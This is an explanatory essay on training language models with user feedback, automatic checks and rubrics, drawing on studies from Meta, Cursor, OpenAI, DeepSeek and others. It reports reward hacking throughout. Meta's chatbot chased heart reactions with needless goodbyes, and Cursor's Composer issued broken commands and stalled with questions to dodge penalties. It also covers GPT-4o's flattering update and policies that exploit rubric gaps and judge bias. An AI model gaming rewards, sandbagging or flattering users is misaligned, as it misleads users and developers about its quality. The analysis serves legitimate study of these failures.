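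Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so their feedback can label good refusals as bad. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. Changing so few labels raised the share of test cases in which a smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a full answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

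Other attempts to learn from conversations have had mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to use what people said was wrong as well as whether they were pleased. This improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Meta tested a simpler signal on its chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict how likely a message was to get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

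The team then trained the chatbot to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7% and cut the helpfulness score by 4%, while a larger weight increased them by 28% and cut the score by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Under the larger weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The chatbot had been over-optimised for hearts, a problem that also occurs with paid labels.

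### Code that users keep or delete

Programmers give feedback every time they accept or ignore a suggestion. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and nothing if it stays silent. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward is

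$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. This method needs neither comparisons nor a separate reward model. The version trained with a more elaborate reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before while having fewer to dismiss.

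Cursor needs fresh data for this method, and it can release a new version and collect the reactions to it in only 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. A labelling vendor typically delivers once a week. In a test on users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

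Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The team at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team fixed both problems and argues that real users make such tricks easier to notice, since people who are trying to get work done will object. This argument is more convincing for code, which has to run, than for conversation, since Meta's users gave more hearts to a less helpful chatbot.

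### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

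OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Newer data and changes to the use of memory may also have contributed, but OpenAI gives no measurement of each one's effect.

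User feedback also helped the update pass its tests. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so testing with user feedback could not reveal the problem that training on it had caused.

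OpenAI said in its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on. Han and colleagues caution that whether someone returns to a chatbot weeks later is difficult to link to any particular answer. OpenAI also said it would block a release over problems such as flattery even when user tests looked good, which again relies on the judgement of trained people.

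### Free use in exchange for votes

Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, gives visitors free access to AI models. Users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, which produces ordinary preference labels. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* marked the site's three-millionth vote in 2025. By June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, and more than 10 million users a month. The two counts may include different kinds of vote, since the site now also covers images, video and software. At $3.13 each, 82 million labels would cost about $257 million.

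Arena doesn't pay its voters, but someone has to pay for the models' answers, and the site has to earn money from the results. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, a business that reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Yupp, a rival with a similar offer, attracted more than 1.3 million users but closed in March for lack of a market, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*, 2026).

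Anyone can vote on Arena, and nobody checks whether voters know the subject. Style also influences their votes. When the *WorldPM* team adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text, its models' results changed considerably on Arena votes but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed written guidelines. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users rather than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. This conclusion is probably too sweeping for simple questions where voters know the answer, but it fits questions where they would need an hour to check.

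Selective testing distorts the rankings that Arena builds from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The individual votes would still reflect voters' preferences, so this is a bigger problem for people who read the rankings than for developers who train on the votes.

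Developers also receive unequal shares of the votes and prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. In its experiments, training on such data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts. This shows that the data is valuable for doing well on Arena, but it's weaker evidence that the data makes a model better elsewhere.

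### How free and plentiful is it?

Some products yield useful signals far more often than others. The table uses the rates above to estimate how much use it takes to collect 100,000 of each signal.

| Signal | How often people give it | Use needed for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a Meta AI message | 0.1% of messages | 100 million messages |
| Positive follow-up in WildChat | 1% of follow-ups | 10 million follow-ups |
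| Negative follow-up in WildChat | 17% of follow-ups | About 590,000 follow-ups |
| Arena vote | About 12 per 100 conversations | About 850,000 conversations |
| Accepting or rejecting a Cursor suggestion | Every suggestion shown | 100,000 suggestions |

A start-up whose chatbot sends 10,000 messages a day would need 27 years to collect 100,000 hearts. A company with a very popular product might collect that many in less than a day. User feedback therefore removes the shortage of labels mainly for the companies that could best afford to buy labels.

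Collecting user feedback also means testing new models on the public. A paid labeller can mark down a bad answer, but a user may act on it. The Meta version trained most strongly to earn heart reactions answered at least a million prompts from real users, and OpenAI's flattering update reached ChatGPT users before the company understood the problem.

Forum votes avoid that risk because they already exist, but they become a poor match for what models now write. Askell and colleagues found that pairs of Reddit comments prepared a model better for judging summaries when the less popular comment was replaced with text from a language model. GitHub's engineers had a similar difficulty when they tried to use past pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review, to train a model to suggest edits. The model avoided editing unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model,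 because pull requests don't show how people edit as they type.

The people who give feedback aren't representative of everyone a model affects. The Stanford team points out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, English-speaking countries. Meta's hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so training on them gives little guidance on topics such as tax. But a large product can collect feedback from far more people than a labelling contract can. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that reward models learned more when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

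Few of these people meant to train an AI model. Reddit's terms, as the Stanford team quotes them, leave ownership of posts with the users and grant a revocable licence to copy and display them. The team collected its data under those terms, without a separate agreement with Reddit. Private conversations raise a harder problem. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Those conversations would be some of the best evidence of whether a model helps people or merely pleases them, but users also have the most reason to keep them private.

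## When can training do without preference labels?

Training needs no preference labels when a computer can check whether an answer is right, as it often can in mathematics and programming. For work without a single right answer, a developer can list what a good answer should contain and have an AI model mark each answer against the list. People still do much of the work, but they write problems and marking criteria instead of choosing between answers. Neither method works well for judging tone or taste, and several developers who use automatic checks still train on preferences.

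### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100, which is 735. The developer stores this answer with the problem, and the model writes eight solutions. A short program compares the final number in each solution with 735 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two solutions have the right answer and score 1, and the other six score 0.

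The training algorithm then compares each solution's reward with those of the whole group:

$$\text{push} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the two correct solutions more likely and the other six less likely. Nobody has to point out where a solution went wrong. Over thousands of problems, methods that tend to reach the right answer become more common.

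If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves some of the time.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without preference labels. The company skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate human-written answers. At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. It earned a reward for matching the stored answer to a mathematics problem, choosing the right option in a multiple-choice science question, or writing a program that passed a set of tests. It also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

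DeepSeek did not use reward models for these problems because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It also left out mathematical proofs, since checking a written proof is much harder than checking a number. A computer can, however, check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

### How far does one problem go?

R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million graded solutions (10,400 × 512). Paying people $3.13 to grade each one would have cost $16.7 million. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of the whole run at $202,000, including generating and grading the solutions.

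The model went through the problems 1.6 times, so each one yielded about 26 graded solutions. That number is less remarkable, since Ziegler and colleagues' policy in 2019 trained on slightly more, about 33 answers for every human label. The main advantage of a check is that it stays accurate as the policy changes. The sum is still 735, whereas a reward model needs fresh labels.

A stored answer can therefore support far more training than DeepSeek used it for. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model write eight solutions per copy, or 1,024 per step. The model's score on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209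 problems. The model began to overfit only after about 1,800 steps, or 1.8 million solutions. By the end of training, its solutions to the training problem mixed the correct steps with a multilingual jumble, but its solutions to the test problems were still readable and accurate.

Training on a different problem alone, about wind pressure on a sail, also worked well, even though its stored answer was slightly wrong. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset recorded it as 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. The team had picked both problems by first training on all 1,209, but almost every other problem they tried also raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems the model could almost never solve.

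These results suggest that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Part of the gain came from writing answers in the expected format. Rewarding the model only for varying its output, without checking its answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. So although one problem can provide over a million training signals, a model can't learn much that is new from it.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

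Most requests have no stored answer to match, but an AI judge can score responses to them with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for one prompt, each weighted by importance. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria it meets.

One medical prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Three of the seven criteria are enough to show how the marking works.

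| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: calculates 780 and gives it all | Answer B: calculates 780, gives 150, no reason | Answer C: gives 150 and explains why, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Reward** | **14** | **5/14 = 0.36** | **10/14 = 0.71** | **9/14 = 0.64** |

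Training on this group would make answer A less likely and the other two more likely. But A still gets over a third of the marks, even though its advice could harm the patient. A developer who wants to prevent this has to give the dose a much larger weight or deduct marks for dangerous advice.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had AI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. They gave the models a reference answer to each prompt, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against the rubrics. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10.

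The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than direct ratings on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In this version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up the weights. A rubric for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, which allowed a comparison with the doctors' own rubrics.

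| What the judge used to score answers in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A doctor's rubric | 34.8% |

A model trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%. A rubric added 8.1 points when the judge had no other guidance, and 4.2 points when it also had a reference answer. The AI's rubrics were about as good as the doctors', but only when the AI had a reference answer to work from. An expert may therefore contribute as much by supplying a good answer as by writing the criteria.

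The evidence for rubrics is weaker than these scores suggest. In the main medical comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to produce answers that this judge rated highly would have scored well. The test also used rubrics, which favours models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids both problems, the relative gain over direct ratings was 7%. The study didn't include a model trained on human comparisons of answers to the same prompts, so it doesn't show whether rubrics are better or worse than preference labels.

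Rubrics can also be useful where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining automatic checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. It also cites rubrics that mark down unsound steps in mathematics, which checking only the final number would miss.

### Who writes the problems and criteria?

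DeepSeek took its mathematics problems from exams and competitions, so people had already written them for other purposes. Its programming problems needed more work because the websites they came from don't publish their tests. DeepSeek had an AI model write programs that generated candidate tests, then checked those tests against solutions that programmers had written years earlier for free. It discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, then kept a selection of the rest that caught mistakes in incorrect solutions.

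No such archive exists for most professional work, so AI companies pay people to create one. *You Could Be Next*, the investigation that 凤凰网 translated, describes an elaborate division of labour. Some workers write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics, use them to judge a chatbot's answers, or write an answer that would earn full marks. Some also explain each step towards that answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. On the first project that Katya joined, each task took several hours, and other people then reviewed the work.

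In the largest projects, lawyers, consultants or bankers build an imaginary workplace. They act as a team, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat, and produce a hundred or more files about a business decision, such as whether a fictional mining company should move into data centres. One worker recalled doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. A second team then looks for tasks in this workplace that an AI model fails at, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. One team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests there are many such projects.

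This work costs more per item than a comparison, but the developer can reuse the result. At the hourly rate behind the $169 expert label, a task and rubric that take four hours to write cost about $675. If the model writes 16 answers to the task, the human cost is $42 per graded answer. If it repeats this 100 times, that cost falls to 42 cents, plus about a cent for an AI judge to mark a short answer. The same $675 would buy four hour-long expert comparisons or about 216 ordinary ones. A rubric therefore becomes cheaper than expert comparisons after grading a few answers, but it has to grade more than 200 to become cheaper than ordinary ones.

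The savings are limited because a rubric applies to only one prompt, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. Rubrics for 20,000 prompts at $675 each would cost $13.5 million. Lambert notes that even AI-written rubrics become a significant expense at this scale, so developers often start from a general rubric for each subject.

A rubric also stops being useful once every answer meets all its criteria, because equal scores give training no basis for changing the model. This is probably one reason companies often want rubrics only for tasks that current models fail. Such tasks take longer to invent as models improve, so the human time per rubric rises, as it does for comparisons.

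### Gaming the check

A check rewards whatever passes it. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

Rubrics have more gaps. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all three criteria and earn full marks even if it also contained a false claim about another drug and four paragraphs of padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this problem in practice. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's when they followed the rubric, but similar judges preferred the starting model's answers when they compared the two without the rubric. According to the study, a model can meet the listed criteria while becoming less accurate, relevant or concise. Using a better judge in training reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because even a perfect judge can apply only the listed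 criteria.

The judge is a second source of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bias and some random noise. The bias may favour long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. Reinforcement learning raises the total score, which may be easier to do by increasing the bias than by improving the answer.

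Developers can watch for this by having two models grade the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger model from a different family both score the policy's answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's average rises from 60 to 80 while the stronger judge's falls from 50 to 45, the policy must be exploiting a weakness in the training judge, because a constant ten-point bias would raise all of that judge's scores equally and couldn't make the two averages diverge. The test will miss any weakness that both judges share.

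Several remedies appeared in 2026. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the list the policy trains on keeps changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's mistakes, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the criteria before training starts.

Some qualities are hard to define in a rubric. Lambert gives an example rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. A judge can count the artefacts and check that each comes from a different culture, but the rubric also requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which the judge has to assess by its own taste. A developer who wants that assessment to reflect people's taste still has to ask people.

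If training works best where checks are reliable, models should improve faster at those tasks than at others. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. In the team's first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This result fits the idea that reliable checks matter, but doesn't establish it, because open-ended research is also longer and messier than the tasks in most tests. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

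### What preference training remains?

Recent technical reports show that developers have added automatic checks but kept preference training. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two families of open models whose developers still train directly on preference pairs. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 3 and Nemotron-Cascade use a mixture of AI feedback and human comparisons from Scale AI.

DeepSeek gives the most detail about what each kind of training contributed. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the company started again with thousands of conversational examples. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, an AI model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. The table follows the model through the later stages. AlpacaEval is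 a test in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| After the conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, including writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After a final stage with checks and preference rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% |

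The automatic checks added 15 points on mathematics but less than 6 on general requests. The final stage added less than 2 points on mathematics and more than 25 on general requests. Preference rewards therefore seem to have contributed something the checks could not, though the final stage also introduced new kinds of prompt.

Those preferences came from DeepSeek's V3 model rather than human labellers. V3 judged each of the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe. The prompt for judging helpfulness came from ArenaHard, another test with an AI judge, so part of the improvement may reflect the preferences of AI judges more than those of people.

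In the final stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training on them, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse.
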